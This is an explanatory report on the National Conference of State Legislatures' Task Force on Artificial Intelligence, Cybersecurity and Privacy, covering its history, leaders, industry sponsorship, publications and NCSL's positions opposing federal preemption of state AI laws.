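# The NCSL Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy

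## What is the task force, and who runs it?

The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy is a bipartisan group of state legislators and legislative staff within the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves U.S. state legislatures and lobbies for them in Washington. Its members study these subjects, meet with officials, experts and companies, and advocate for the states' interests with Congress. It began in 2016 as a group focused only on cybersecurity and took its present name in late summer 2023.

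According to NCSL (2024), legislative leaders voted to found it in Albuquerque in 1974, and it came into existence on January 1, 1975. It represents the legislatures of the states, territories and commonwealths, and serves lawmakers and their staff. Its mission includes helping legislatures exchange information and protecting them from "unwarranted federal preemption," according to NCSL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The report lists 11 standing committees (the permanent subject committees) with 2,167 members, and seven task forces with 433. NCSL asks legislatures for dues, and fiscal year 2024 was the first in 15 years in which all 50 state legislatures paid at least part of them.

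### Preemption, moratoriums and floors

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also include a clause that bars states from regulating a subject at all. In 2024 Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on AI, meant to protect the public from bias in AI systems that help make decisions. If Congress passed a statute on such bias with a preemption clause, a law like Colorado's would no longer apply, even if it were stricter than the federal one.

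When it is unclear whether federal law preempts a state law, courts decide. The trade group NetChoice sued Utah over a law on minors' use of social media, arguing in part that a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, preempted it. Tabin (2024), in *NCSL's AI Task Force Expands Its Reach and Scope*, reported that the judge had dismissed that claim while other constitutional challenges continued.

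A moratorium, in this debate, is a proposed federal ban on states enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years. Congress would not have to replace those laws with federal rules. The version before Congress in 2025 would have lasted ten years. Under a moratorium without exceptions, New Hampshire, for example, would keep its law on AI-generated election deepfakes but could not enforce it until the moratorium ended. The state was among more than a dozen that passed such laws in 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers explore AI benefits, risks at national summit* (2024). In January of that year, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the presidential primary.

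A federal floor is a national minimum standard that states may exceed. If Congress set a floor requiring companies to check hiring software for bias once a year, a law like Colorado's could still require a check every quarter, whereas a federal ceiling would prevent states from requiring the extra checks.

Actual bills do not always fit one of these categories. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it combined preemption of one class of laws with a moratorium's time limit. Federal preemption was still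 unsettled in early December 2026, when a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about it on a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

### From cybersecurity to AI

NCSL set up its first task force on cybersecurity in March 2016 and gave it two years. In an interview that June with NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, NCSL's senior federal affairs counsel, Susan Frederick, explained the need for such work (*Perspectives from Partners*, 2016). She said legislators got most of their information on cybersecurity from the popular press and little from the experts who ran their states' systems. She called that a problem because the same legislators set those experts' budgets.

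The members first met in Minneapolis on May 21, 2016. NCSL's *Cybersecurity Task Force Minneapolis MN Executive Committee Meeting* (2016) reports that a survey had found a gap between how ready legislators thought state networks were and how ready they were, and that members reviewed the dispute between Apple and the FBI over encryption. The task force therefore discussed privacy from its first meeting, seven years before the word was added to its name. At the second meeting, in Chicago that August, Minnesota's chief information officer said the state put only two percent of its technology spending into cybersecurity (NCSL, 2016).

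The group continued after its two years ended. NCSL's *Task Force on Cybersecurity* (2019), an agenda for that summer's annual meeting, still has the original subject in its title. By June 2023 the heading also included privacy, as in NCSL's *Cybersecurity Task Force and Privacy Work Group* (2023), the agenda for a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. The morning of that meeting was about AI. A computer scientist explained how an AI system works, and then two companies described how they used AI.

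NCSL added AI to the task force's name later that year, between August 10 and September 28. On August 10, when NCSL (2023) announced a primer on AI regulation, it credited the "Task Force on Cybersecurity and Privacy Work Group." On September 28, members met in Washington under the heading of NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2023), with the privacy work group listed separately below. The renamed task force was the same group with the same co-chairs. Tabin, an NCSL legislative director, wrote in October 2024 that the task force was nearly ten years past its inception, but it was eight and a half years old.

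### Members

The task force had 34 legislators and five legislative staff in August 2023, the last time NCSL gave a head count for it by name. NCSL's *Cybersecurity Conversation Guide* (2021) includes a full list of names, which is undated but comes from the group's early years. It lists 18 legislators, including the co-chairs, and seven staff, from 19 states. By 2023 the number of legislators had almost doubled, while the number of staff had fallen.

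It is hard to tell whether the task force has grown since. NCSL's annual report lists 433 task force members across seven groups, an average of about 62 per group, but gives no breakdown. More than 100 people attended the task force's August 2024 meeting in Louisville, but that figure includes legislative staff and private-sector members of NCSL's foundation, so it doesn't show how many members the task force has.

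Under NCSL's bylaws, the president appoints legislators as officers and members of its bodies, with the approval or authorization of the Executive Committee, NCSL's governing board of legislators and staff. The committee also approves the task forces. NCSL's *Executive Committee Winter Meeting* (2025) shows that this approval was on the committee's agenda in August 2024 and again in January 2025. So the task force is formally a temporary body that depends on repeated approval, though it has lasted a decade.

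Members often hold other NCSL posts. Wayne Harper, a Utah Republican on the early roster, was NCSL's president in 2024–25. Senator Bob Duff, a Connecticut Democrat, was a co-chair of the standing committees when he moderated two sessions at the task force's February 2025 meeting. He became NCSL's vice president that summer. This overlap makes it easy to mistake the work of NCSL's officers or standing committees for the task force's.

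The task force is easy to confuse with three other groups that have similar names. NCSL's coordinating committee for legislative staff had a separate work group on AI in January 2025. The organization Future Caucus runs a National Task Force on State AI Policy, and its *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025) lists the 12 members, six from each party. One of that group's co-chairs, Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah, spoke on AI at NCSL's summit in July 2026, but the group is not part of NCSL. The task force is also separate from the bipartisan multistate working group on AI whose members told Pluribus News in 2024 that they hoped to see comprehensive bills in a dozen or more states.

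### Leaders

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a California Democrat, and Senator Thomas Alexander, a South Carolina Republican, have co-chaired the task force for most of its existence. Irwin was co-chair by August 2016, and both signed the conversation guide. The agenda from NCSL (2025) shows them still presiding in Tampa in February 2025.

Irwin had worked on cybersecurity before taking the job. In early 2016 she chaired a California Assembly select committee on the subject, and GovTech's *Legislating Cybersecurity* describes her part in a contentious hearing on an audit of the state's defenses. The state's chief information security officer stepped down a few weeks later. Irwin later sponsored California's law requiring makers of internet-connected devices to build in reasonable security features. Oregon enacted a similar law, according to a newsletter for task force members (NCSL, 2019).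 She also wrote a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

Alexander is president of the South Carolina Senate, and his standing in the state comes more from that office than from technology bills. In its accounts of the task force, NCSL does not credit him with any AI or privacy law.

The co-vice chairs have the longer record on AI and privacy laws. Senator James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat whom Pluribus News identified as vice chair in August 2024, wrote his state's 2022 consumer privacy law. He also sponsored broad AI bills that the state Senate passed in 2024 and 2025, but the House took up neither. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, wrote the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act of 2023 and the state's 2025 AI law. The AI law bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, including unlawful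 discrimination, and lets companies test systems under relaxed rules. Capriglione also sat on NCSL's Executive Committee in 2024 and 2025.

It is uncertain whether all four still held these posts in December 2026. The Tampa agenda is the latest dated evidence for the co-chairs. Maroney was a panelist in NCSL's *Understanding the AI EO* (2026), a January webinar on President Trump's executive order on AI. He also spoke at the Chicago summit in July, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (2026). Both times he appeared as a Connecticut senator, with no mention of the task force.

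The calendar will in any case break up the team:

- Irwin first won her seat in 2014, and California's twelve-year limit on legislative service ends her time in the Assembly in December 2026.
- Capriglione announced in 2025 that he would not run again, so his term ends in January 2027.
- Maroney's seat was on the ballot in November 2026, as every Connecticut Senate seat is every two years. His current term runs to January 2027.
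- Alexander did not face voters in 2026. South Carolina next elects its Senate in 2028 and has no term limits for legislators.

The task force consists of serving legislators and staff, so NCSL will probably need to replace at least one co-chair and one vice chair, if it has not already done so. NCSL's president chooses the replacements. Marcus Evans, an Illinois Democrat, became president in the summer of 2025, and Barry Usher, a Montana Republican, was next in line.

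### Staff and money

A few NCSL employees in two offices do the task force's continuing work and provide much of its continuity as legislators come and go. Heather Morton, in Denver, has been on the task force's staff since its early years, and in 2023 she directed NCSL's work on financial services, technology and communications. Her counterpart in Washington is Frederick, who gave that first interview in 2016 and was still senior federal affairs counsel in May 2024. That month, she and Tabin briefed members in Québec City on the privacy, AI and cybersecurity business before Congress (Tabin and Frederick, 2024, *Federal Legislative Update*). Tabin had become a senior legislative director by January 2026. The Washington office follows and lobbies Congress and the federal agencies. At the Providence meeting in 2023, one employee from each office jointly gave the update on state and federal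 activity.

Part of the money comes from business, through the NCSL Foundation for State Legislatures. The Foundation dates from 1982 and had 307 sponsors in 2025, including corporations, unions and nonprofits. Sponsors pay from $10,000 for the silver tier to $50,000 or more for the top one. In fiscal year 2025 the Foundation provided $3.4 million for NCSL work beyond what dues cover, compared with the nearly $16 million in grants and contracts that NCSL's research staff brought in the year before. Some of the Foundation's money goes directly to this task force, and the Tampa agenda includes a thank-you to the Foundation for making the meeting possible.

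The task force has also had its own sponsors. The early guide lists ten, including Microsoft, AT&T, Walmart and an office of the Department of Defense. The agenda listed 18 in June 2023 and 24 by September, when the task force's name changed. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were on both lists, and Alibaba and Deloitte were among the additions. The September meeting took place at the AT&T Forum, named for another sponsor. Many of these companies build or sell products that state AI and privacy laws would regulate, and representatives of some also speak at the meetings. Membership is limited to legislators and legislative staff, so the sponsoring companies are not members. NCSL's annual report does not give the task force's budget, so the share that sponsors cover is unknown.

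### What it can decide

The task force cannot bind any state. NCSL's rules of procedure let task forces consider federal issues, exchange information, formulate policy positions and develop recommendations on state issues. Even a position that NCSL formally adopts, through a separate process, guides NCSL's own lobbying but does not oblige any legislature to act. Irwin and Alexander can recommend a bill to every state legislature, but any legislature can ignore the recommendation, whether or not it pays NCSL dues.

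## What has it produced since 2023?

Since 2023 the task force has published a general report on AI and at least three shorter briefs under its name, and held at least seven meetings. NCSL employees write the publications, and task force members review drafts at their business meetings.

### The 2023 primer

NCSL's *Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "A Primer," came out on August 10, 2023. Three NCSL employees, Erlinda Doherty, Susan Frederick and Heather Morton, wrote it with the task force's input, though Stateline's *What is artificial intelligence?* (2023) attributed it to the task force. The idea came from the members, who thought legislators needed "intense education efforts" on AI. At their June meeting in Providence, they had reviewed drafts of work in progress, probably including this one. The staff quoted Sorelle Friedler, the Haverford College computer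 scientist who had explained AI systems to the members on the morning of the Providence meeting.

The primer proposes wording for defining AI in law and, according to Pluribus News' *NCSL report aims to help lawmakers navigate AI*, recommends that states settle on a common definition. Stateline found that every state with a definition had a different one. The wording determines which products a law covers. Connecticut's 2023 law covers systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight" or that improve by learning from data. Texas's definition, from the same year, includes learning and adapting. A fixed scoring formula written by a person might therefore count as AI in Connecticut but not in Texas.

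Some experts doubted that legislators needed a definition of AI. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Stateline that lawmakers could set criteria for a particular use, such as hiring, and apply them to any algorithm. That works for a law about one use, but a law requiring every state agency to list its AI systems still needs to define which systems count.

The primer also covers the benefits and risks of AI in several sectors, including financial services, criminal justice, employment and transportation. Route Fifty's *Regulate AI?* (2023) gives examples. In finance, AI could make lending and investment "less emotional and more analytic." Police could use it to detect gunshots and map crime, and cars already used it for braking and changing lanes. The main risk in Route Fifty's account is that designers can build bias and inaccuracies into algorithms. The primer also gives legislators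 summaries of state and federal activity and of leading private-sector frameworks for governing AI.

Route Fifty reported four options for legislatures, which they can combine:

- Regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring.
- Wait to see how existing laws work in areas such as employment, housing and health care.
- Require state agencies to check whether their AI treats some groups differently without justification.
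- Require disclosure when an organization uses AI for purposes such as hiring decisions.

The primer warned that "we are in a time of urgency." But Senator Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky Republican on the task force who helped present it to reporters, urged legislators to take their time. He feared that many of them were making policy without understanding AI, and said he was still learning himself. Most legislatures were already moving slowly. By the primer's count, at least 25 states had considered AI measures that year and 14 had passed some, but most of the measures that passed only set up groups to study AI.

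### The issue briefs

Three later briefs carry the task force's name. NCSL employees wrote all three, and Chelsea Canada, of its technology program, is an author of each. The briefs summarize federal and state action without recommending a particular bill. The business agenda for the members' February 2025 meeting in Tampa included an overview of the AI issue briefs.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Hooshidary, Canada and Jacquinot, October 2024) is a brief that covers hiring, employee privacy, surveillance and retraining. It cites a 2019 Illinois law that requires employers who use AI to analyze video interviews to notify applicants, explain the technology and get their consent. The brief also shows how much state privacy laws differ. California's protects employment data, while Colorado's does not count employees or job applicants as consumers.

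*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024), published in November, covers the states' own use of AI. By then, at least 30 states had issued guidance to their agencies, and at least ten had told agencies to list the AI they used. Washington State's 2023 inventory, for example, covered 8,379 applications, of which the state classified 129 as automated decision systems. The paper also describes how states buy AI. In Ohio, for instance, a council from several agencies must approve new generative AI software after reviewing its risks, privacy and security.

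*Artificial Intelligence in Law Enforcement* (Ezeh, Widgery and Canada, 2025) is a brief from January 2025. It reports that no state or locality had a comprehensive set of laws on police use of AI, though states had regulated specific tools. Alabama, for example, bars police from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition match, and at least 15 states require warrants for police drones. The brief also covers President Trump's repeal that month of President Biden's executive order on AI. It is the most recent publication known to carry the task force's name, although in Tampa members discussed further work for 2025.

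NCSL publishes other AI material that is easy to mistake for the task force's. In September 2024 NCSL (2024) announced a white paper on AI in elections. Its subtitle is much like those of the briefs, but the announcement does not mention the task force. NCSL's staff also maintain a database of state AI legislation and published the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2024). Members use these resources too. Tabin and Canada's slides for the staff's Tampa briefing end with links to the toolkit and to lists of bills.

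### The meetings

Members spend much of their meeting time on cybersecurity and privacy. In Providence, after a morning on AI, an FBI agent and a security company executive explained how ransomware negotiations work. Later, Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland and TikTok's senior director of policy discussed state bans on apps like TikTok on government devices.

NCSL's staff brief members on new legislation. At the January 2024 meeting in Las Vegas, NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024) reported that states had considered at least 115 AI bills and resolutions in 2023 and passed 27. At the same meeting, Frederick's *Federal Update* (2024) covered Biden's executive order and a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that Section 230 gives websites. At the May meeting in Québec City, NCSL's *State Legislative Update* (2024) included a map of that year's AI bills.

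The Louisville meeting that August had more speakers from government. Tabin reported that a White House official discussed how the administration was carrying out Biden's order. Senator Robert Rodriguez of Colorado explained how he had helped pass his state's AI law. Members also heard that some state security chiefs thought federal cybersecurity grants were too small to make much difference.

At the Tampa meeting, members could tour the port by boat or visit a medical simulation center. The next morning, NASCIO told them that state chief information officers had ranked AI second among their priorities for 2025, behind cybersecurity (Robinson, 2025, *Generative AI in the States*). The latest meeting on record was in San Diego on January 15–16, 2026, according to NASCIO's calendar.

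### One day in Washington

The September 29, 2023, meeting at the AT&T Forum is an example of what members hear and from whom. Privacy officials from North Carolina and Texas spent 75 minutes on AI and data protection. Microsoft then had half an hour to present its AI tools, its approach to ethics and "considerations for policymakers when considering legislation." Two NASCIO officials spent 50 minutes on how states were spending their cybersecurity money, and Google had the last half hour before lunch.

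Over lunch, Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, an Oregon legislative analyst and an NCSL employee described recent state laws. In the afternoon, co-chair Jacqui Irwin, Senator Wayne Harper of Utah and an executive from Okta, which sells login security, spent an hour on defenses against cyberattacks. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, then presented for half an hour on reducing bias in AI. Speakers from the nonprofit research organization MITRE and the government contractor Maximus spoke at the last session, which covered health care. The members then spent 45 minutes on their own business.

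Microsoft, Google and BSA had 90 minutes to themselves, and the state officials and NASCIO had 125 minutes. No consumer or civil rights group was on the program.

### Who speaks

The agendas for Providence, Washington and Tampa list every speaker. The table leaves out moderators and the co-chairs' welcomes and business sessions. It counts NASCIO's speakers as government because the association represents state officials, and Cyber Florida's as university because the center is part of the University of South Florida.

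| Type of speaker | Providence, June 2023 | Washington, Sept. 2023 | Tampa, Feb. 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade groups | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Government | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Universities | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Other nonprofit research | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advocacy groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legislators, legislative staff and NCSL staff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Companies and trade groups supplied 12 of the 25 speakers from outside the legislatures and NCSL. Seven of the nine industry speakers in 2023 came from organizations listed as sponsors of the meeting where they spoke. The other two came from TikTok and Maximus. The agenda for the Tampa meeting lists no separate sponsors.

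Industry's share was larger in sessions on AI. The Washington and Tampa agendas include five short sessions called "snapshots," each with a company or trade group as the only speaker: Microsoft, Google and BSA in Washington, and Adobe and OpenAI in Tampa.

### Does industry shape the work?

The worry is that companies pay to teach legislators about products those legislators may later regulate. A legislator new to the subject could come to see the companies' preferred rules as normal. The companies also have access to legislators outside the sessions. For example, Google held a reception on AI for legislators during the 2024 Louisville summit, according to Pluribus News' *AI takes center stage at NCSL summit*.

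The publications raise a similar problem. In the brief on government, Hooshidary and colleagues use Microsoft, Deloitte, Skydio and Credo AI as examples of companies offering ideas or services to governments. They do not mention that Microsoft, Deloitte and the drone maker Skydio had sponsored the task force a year earlier. They do include Deloitte's warning about the legal, ethical, privacy and security problems of government AI, but they should have told readers about the sponsorship.

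BSA's talk offers the best way to test whether industry's ideas reached state bills. The slides, *AI Snapshot* (2023), distinguish developers, who build AI systems, from deployers, who use them. This distinction matters to software companies because it limits their responsibility for what customers do with their products. The slides also cover impact assessments (reviews of possible harm) for high-risk AI, and the last one gives contact details for BSA's senior director of state advocacy.

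State bills often took the same approach. Slides in the task force's papers from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, list separate duties for developers and deployers as a typical feature of state proposals. BSA's talk may not have been the cause, since Connecticut required impact assessments for its agencies' AI before BSA spoke, and the European Union was writing similar distinctions into its AI Act.

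Members have also heard from people with other interests. A session in Louisville on AI in finance included the Consumer Federation of America, the association of state securities regulators and the American Bankers Association. Tabin reported that the panelists saw benefits for investors and agreed that regulators needed to oversee the technology. The session was more balanced than the AI snapshots, but it was only one session, and the account comes from an NCSL employee.

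The leaders' later bills are stronger evidence against the idea that industry controls the task force. Irwin's 2024 law on training data affects companies that had sponsored her task force, such as Google. The co-vice chairs, Maroney and Capriglione, also later sponsored broad AI bills. Industry's presence did not stop these members from regulating. It may still have influenced the details, such as who has to carry out an assessment, but the agendas are not enough to determine whether it did.

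### Use in the states

No state law is known to have drawn on the primer or the briefs. The clearest link is to Oregon, where NCSL staff's slides for the state's AI task force listed the primer among several online resources in August 2024. This shows that the task force knew of the primer, but not that it used it. The association of state workforce agencies also lists the primer in its online library.

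Connecticut passed its 2023 law on government AI before the primer came out, so that law is not evidence of the primer's influence, even though Maroney both helps lead the task force and sponsors AI bills in the state. When he spoke in Washington that September, he was telling other members about recent laws. Rodriguez likewise spoke in Louisville after Colorado had passed its AI law. In both cases the task force helped spread a state's experience to other legislators, which could have influenced later bills without leaving any record. Irwin told Tabin that members had found the information and coordination "immensely helpful," though as co-chair she had reason to praise the task force's work.

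Legislatures also get advice directly from NCSL's staff. In March 2026, NCSL's Adam Kuckuk was due to brief a committee on national trends in AI legislation, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026). A state can therefore use NCSL's AI research without the task force's involvement.

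## How does NCSL decide its position on AI, and what is it?

NCSL adopts its positions on federal policy by a three-fourths vote of the states at its annual summit, after a standing committee approves the text. On AI, it opposes any federal preemption of state laws but supports minimum federal standards that states can exceed. Its Technology and Communications Committee has handled the main AI text every year since 2024. No version lists the task force as a sponsor.

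### From proposal to position

NCSL takes positions in two forms. A directive is a broad statement that stays in force until the states change it, although a committee must review it at least every four years. A resolution is usually more specific, and it expires at the next summit unless the states reaffirm it.

The steps below come from NCSL (2025) and from Storey's *Memorandum Regarding Proposed Amendments to NCSL Rules of Procedure* (2026), which NCSL's chief executive sent to legislators and staff before that year's summit:

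1. A legislator files a text at least 30 days before the summit's business meeting.
2. The legislators who co-chair the standing committees as a whole refer it to the committee for its subject.
3. The committee votes, with members from at least ten states present.
4. If no state votes against the text, it goes on the consent calendar. If any state does, it goes on the debate calendar. Any three states can move a text from the consent calendar to the debate calendar.
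5. The states vote at the business meeting, with at least 20 present.

Each state has one vote at both stages, and a text needs votes from three-fourths of the states that answered the latest quorum call. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no. With the minimum of 20 states present, 15 could set NCSL's position. Territories count as states, so Guam's vote counts as much as California's. Legislative staff can join the discussion but cannot vote. Most votes are by voice, which leaves no list of how each state voted.

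A committee can also adopt a position between summits, but it must present the position as the committee's own. In an emergency, NCSL can adopt a position with full force before the next summit.

NCSL's rules require committee directives and resolutions to be consistent with state sovereignty and with protection from "unwarranted federal preemption," so a committee could hardly propose that Congress take over the regulation of AI. In practice, legislators decide how firmly to oppose preemption and what exceptions to allow.

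NCSL's adopted positions guide its lobbying. They also limit which grant funders' positions it can advocate, because guidelines in its *Executive Committee Book* (2024) require any such position to be consistent with NCSL's adopted policy.

### From "could interfere" to "strongly opposes"

Representative Jason Saine, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a resolution on AI for the August 2024 summit in Louisville. The text, in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024), mentions preemption only in its preamble, as something that "could interfere" with states' efforts to meet their residents' needs. In the milder requests that follow, NCSL asks Congress to consult the states, support their ability to pass their own laws, and not usurp their power over areas they traditionally oversee. The last request arguably left room for federal control of matters that states had no tradition of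 regulating, such as safety tests for advanced AI models.

In 2025 Representative Angelo Puppolo, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a directive to replace the resolution. NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025) labels it "previously a resolution," which suggests the states had adopted Saine's text. NCSL now "strongly opposes any attempt" by Congress, federal agencies or the administration to preempt state AI laws. NCSL is also firmer in predicting that preemption "would interfere" with the states' ability to respond as the technology changes. Congress considered the ten-year moratorium that year, but the directive does not mention it.

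The directive passed its committee with no votes against it, and NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2025) includes it with the same wording. Because it was a directive, the position would no longer lapse after a year.

The committee's co-chairs, Representatives Cindy Ryu, a Washington Democrat, and Paul Cutler, a Utah Republican, introduced an amended version for the July 2026 summit in Chicago. The language on preemption had become firmer in 2025, and their draft, in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026), leaves the sentence opposing preemption unchanged. Most of its additions concern what the federal government should do.

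| Subject | 2024 resolution | 2025 directive | 2026 amended directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | "Could interfere" with state efforts | "Strongly opposes any attempt" | Same as 2025 |
| Federal standards | Should support states' ability to pass their own laws | Strong baseline that states can build on | Adds savings clauses and transition periods |
| Transparency | No request | People have a right to know when AI is in use and how it makes decisions | Adds required reporting for models that pose major risks |
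| Research | Federal investment, with findings shared with states | "Increased" investment | "Responsible" investment |
| Jobs | Displacement named as a risk | Training for workers and students | Adds better data on jobs that AI eliminates, creates or changes |
| Deepfakes | No request | Prevent fake intimate images and other malicious uses | Adds election deepfakes |
| Government use of AI | No request | No request | Explainable systems, checks for accuracy and bias, human oversight |
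| AI incidents | No request | No request | Voluntary reporting |
| Tests before release | No request | No request | Required for the most advanced systems |

### What the 2026 version adds

A savings clause in a federal law keeps certain state laws in force. If Congress regulated hiring software, for example, a savings clause could let a state keep enforcing its own stricter rules. A transition period gives states time to adjust to a new federal law. NCSL wants both so that states can keep enforcing their laws. But the request for transition periods is a little odd given NCSL's opposition to all preemption, since states would need one mainly if a federal law was going to change what they could do. It may be a fallback in case Congress preempts state laws anyway.

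Risk-based regulation means stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, so software that rejects job applicants would get more scrutiny than software that sorts holiday photos. NCSL asks Congress for "narrow baseline expectations" covering clearly defined high-risk uses, and wants states to keep the flexibility to handle concerns in particular sectors. The directive also calls for a "strong baseline," which is compatible with a narrow one if the federal rules are strict but apply to few uses. It does not define a high-risk use, though it names employment, housing, education, health care and elections as sectors where states are well placed to judge the risks.

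NCSL also wants a voluntary system for sharing information about AI failures and unexpected harmful behavior. This would be easier to set up than a mandatory system, but companies could choose not to report their worst failures.

For the most advanced generative AI, by contrast, NCSL wants the federal government to require evaluations before deployment for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. This is the most demanding request in any of the three texts, but the directive does not specify a threshold for "most advanced," who would run the evaluations, or what would happen to a model that did badly.

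In other additions, NCSL asks for federal money, data and technical expertise to help states enforce their laws. It also wants governments and companies to keep enough skilled workers to run critical systems if the AI fails.

The committee's draft is not a reliable guide to the final wording. One copy still has old and new words side by side, as in "responsible robust federal investments." The consent calendar, NCSL's *Policies and Directives* (2026), has a clean version of that phrase and four additions of substance:

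- Election deepfakes join the list of malicious uses, and NCSL now wants to hold people accountable for them as well as prevent them.
- Employment joins the government functions in which AI needs human oversight.
- Incident reports should cover civil rights issues.
- Federal education campaigns should cover the harms that AI could cause without guardrails.

The calendar lists the text as a "consent resolution," which would mean it expires in 2027. The label is probably a mistake, because the text amends a directive and has none of the "whereas" clauses that begin the resolutions in the same calendar. The calendar predates the states' vote, so it does not show whether they adopted the text, but no state had opposed it in committee.

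### A floor without a ceiling

Under this position, NCSL could accept federal rules on AI only if states remained free to go further. It would have to oppose the three-year preemption in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, because the directive makes no exception for temporary measures.

NCSL is more flexible on some other subjects. In its 2025 banking directive, which is in the same calendar as Puppolo's text, NCSL recognizes the economic benefit of a uniform national credit reporting system and accepts preemption "in limited areas." It also asks Congress to keep any preemption on data breaches narrow. The AI directive has no comparable concession.

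In its directive on the internet and electronic commerce, NCSL used to oppose "blanket" preemption of state privacy laws but acknowledge that there "may be a need for uniformity," because data crosses state lines. That position was hard to reconcile with the AI directive, because privacy bills often regulate AI. In May 2024 Tabin and Frederick briefed the task force on one such bill, the draft American Privacy Rights Act. It would have preempted most state privacy laws and let people opt out of algorithms used in decisions about housing, jobs, credit and health care. NCSL could have accepted some uniformity in such a bill under the old internet directive, but the AI directive would have required it to oppose any part that overrode state AI laws.

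Cutler introduced an update to the internet directive in 2025. The NCSL committee book still contains the sentence on uniformity, next to a new passage supporting federal standards that states can exceed. The consent calendar has only the new passage, so the version that went to the states no longer included the concession on uniformity.

The two directives are now largely consistent, since both support a floor, but NCSL opposes "blanket" preemption of privacy laws and "any attempt" to preempt AI laws. NCSL might therefore accept a bill that preempted a few state privacy rules, unless it also preempted state AI laws.

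### Liability insurance

Senator Victoria Gu, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a separate position in 2024 on insurance for advanced AI. She was concerned that an AI system could cause more harm than its developer could pay for, leaving victims without compensation. In her resolution, she asked Congress to work with state insurance regulators to encourage insurers to develop coverage, with requirements based on how dangerous a system's capabilities might be. If riskier systems cost more to insure, developers have a financial reason to make them safer. That argument is strongest if insurance is compulsory, but she did not directly ask Congress to require it.

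Gu tried again in 2025 with a directive. She specified that the insurance should cover developers as well as the organizations that deploy their systems, and gave examples of high-risk uses, including autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis. The committee book calls this a "new directive" without the note "previously a resolution" that it attaches to Puppolo's text, so the 2024 version probably failed.

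It is unclear what happened to the 2025 version. It is not on the consent calendar, so it did not pass in committee unanimously, but the states could still have adopted it from the debate calendar. A 2025 resolution on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet access, was also missing from the consent calendar, yet the 2026 committee book calls it a former resolution. The 2026 AI directive does not mention insurance.

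### Did the task force shape the position?

The task force could have shaped these texts, but there is no direct evidence that it did. NCSL's rules let task forces formulate positions, but a proposal must go through a standing committee to reach the states. Ryu and Cutler introduced theirs as co-chairs of such a committee. The last full list of task force members dates from the group's early years, so it does not show whether Ryu, Cutler, Saine or Puppolo were members when they introduced their texts.

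Staff are the strongest link between the task force and NCSL's policymaking. In 2025 Barrie Tabin, who had briefed the task force on federal legislation, was the NCSL contact for policy texts in both committees that handled the proposals on AI, finance and insurance. Susan Frederick and Nicole Ezeh, who had worked on the task force's meetings and publications, were the contacts for other committees. Senator Bob Duff, who moderated sessions in Tampa, co-chaired the standing committees, which gave him a say in which committee received a proposal but not necessarily in its wording.

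Some ideas came up at the task force before they appeared in NCSL's positions. In the May 2024 briefing, Tabin and Frederick described a Senate working group's AI plan, which proposed a public awareness campaign and a framework for deciding when models need evaluation before deployment. Saine's resolution called for such a campaign three months later, and the 2026 directive calls for such evaluations. But the Senate plan was public, so the sponsors could have taken both ideas directly from it.

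The lack of credit is evidence against a large role, because NCSL does credit task forces when they contribute. It acknowledged the AI task force's input on the 2023 primer, and in 2025 it listed the Health Innovations Task Force as a co-sponsor of a resolution on AI in health care. A January 2025 report to NCSL's Executive Committee credits members of the higher education task force with taking their recommendations to congressional staff. The same report describes NCSL employees meeting congressional staff about AI and preemption, with no mention of the AI task force.

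NCSL's agenda for the Tampa meeting, held six months before the states considered Puppolo's directive, has no item on drafting a position, but members discussed their "2025 Work Product," which could have included a position. The rules in Storey's memorandum require each task force to write a summary of every meeting, including any roll-call votes. Those summaries, if they exist, could show whether members ever debated or voted on a draft.

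## What did it do against federal preemption?

The task force's only documented action of its own against federal preemption was a lobbying visit to Capitol Hill in November 2025. NCSL's officers and Executive Committee made most of the organization's other protests. Congress dropped preemption from two bills in 2025, and by early December 2026 it had not passed a general law overriding state AI laws.

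### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025 House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority. On May 14 NCSL (2025) announced that it had written to the House Energy and Commerce Committee to oppose the moratorium. NCSL objected that the provision would nullify existing state rules as well as block new ones. It argued that "legislative flexibility is essential" because AI's effects on privacy, fraud, jobs and public safety keep changing. It also noted that at least 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced about 550 AI bills that year. The announcement does not name a signer or mention the task force.

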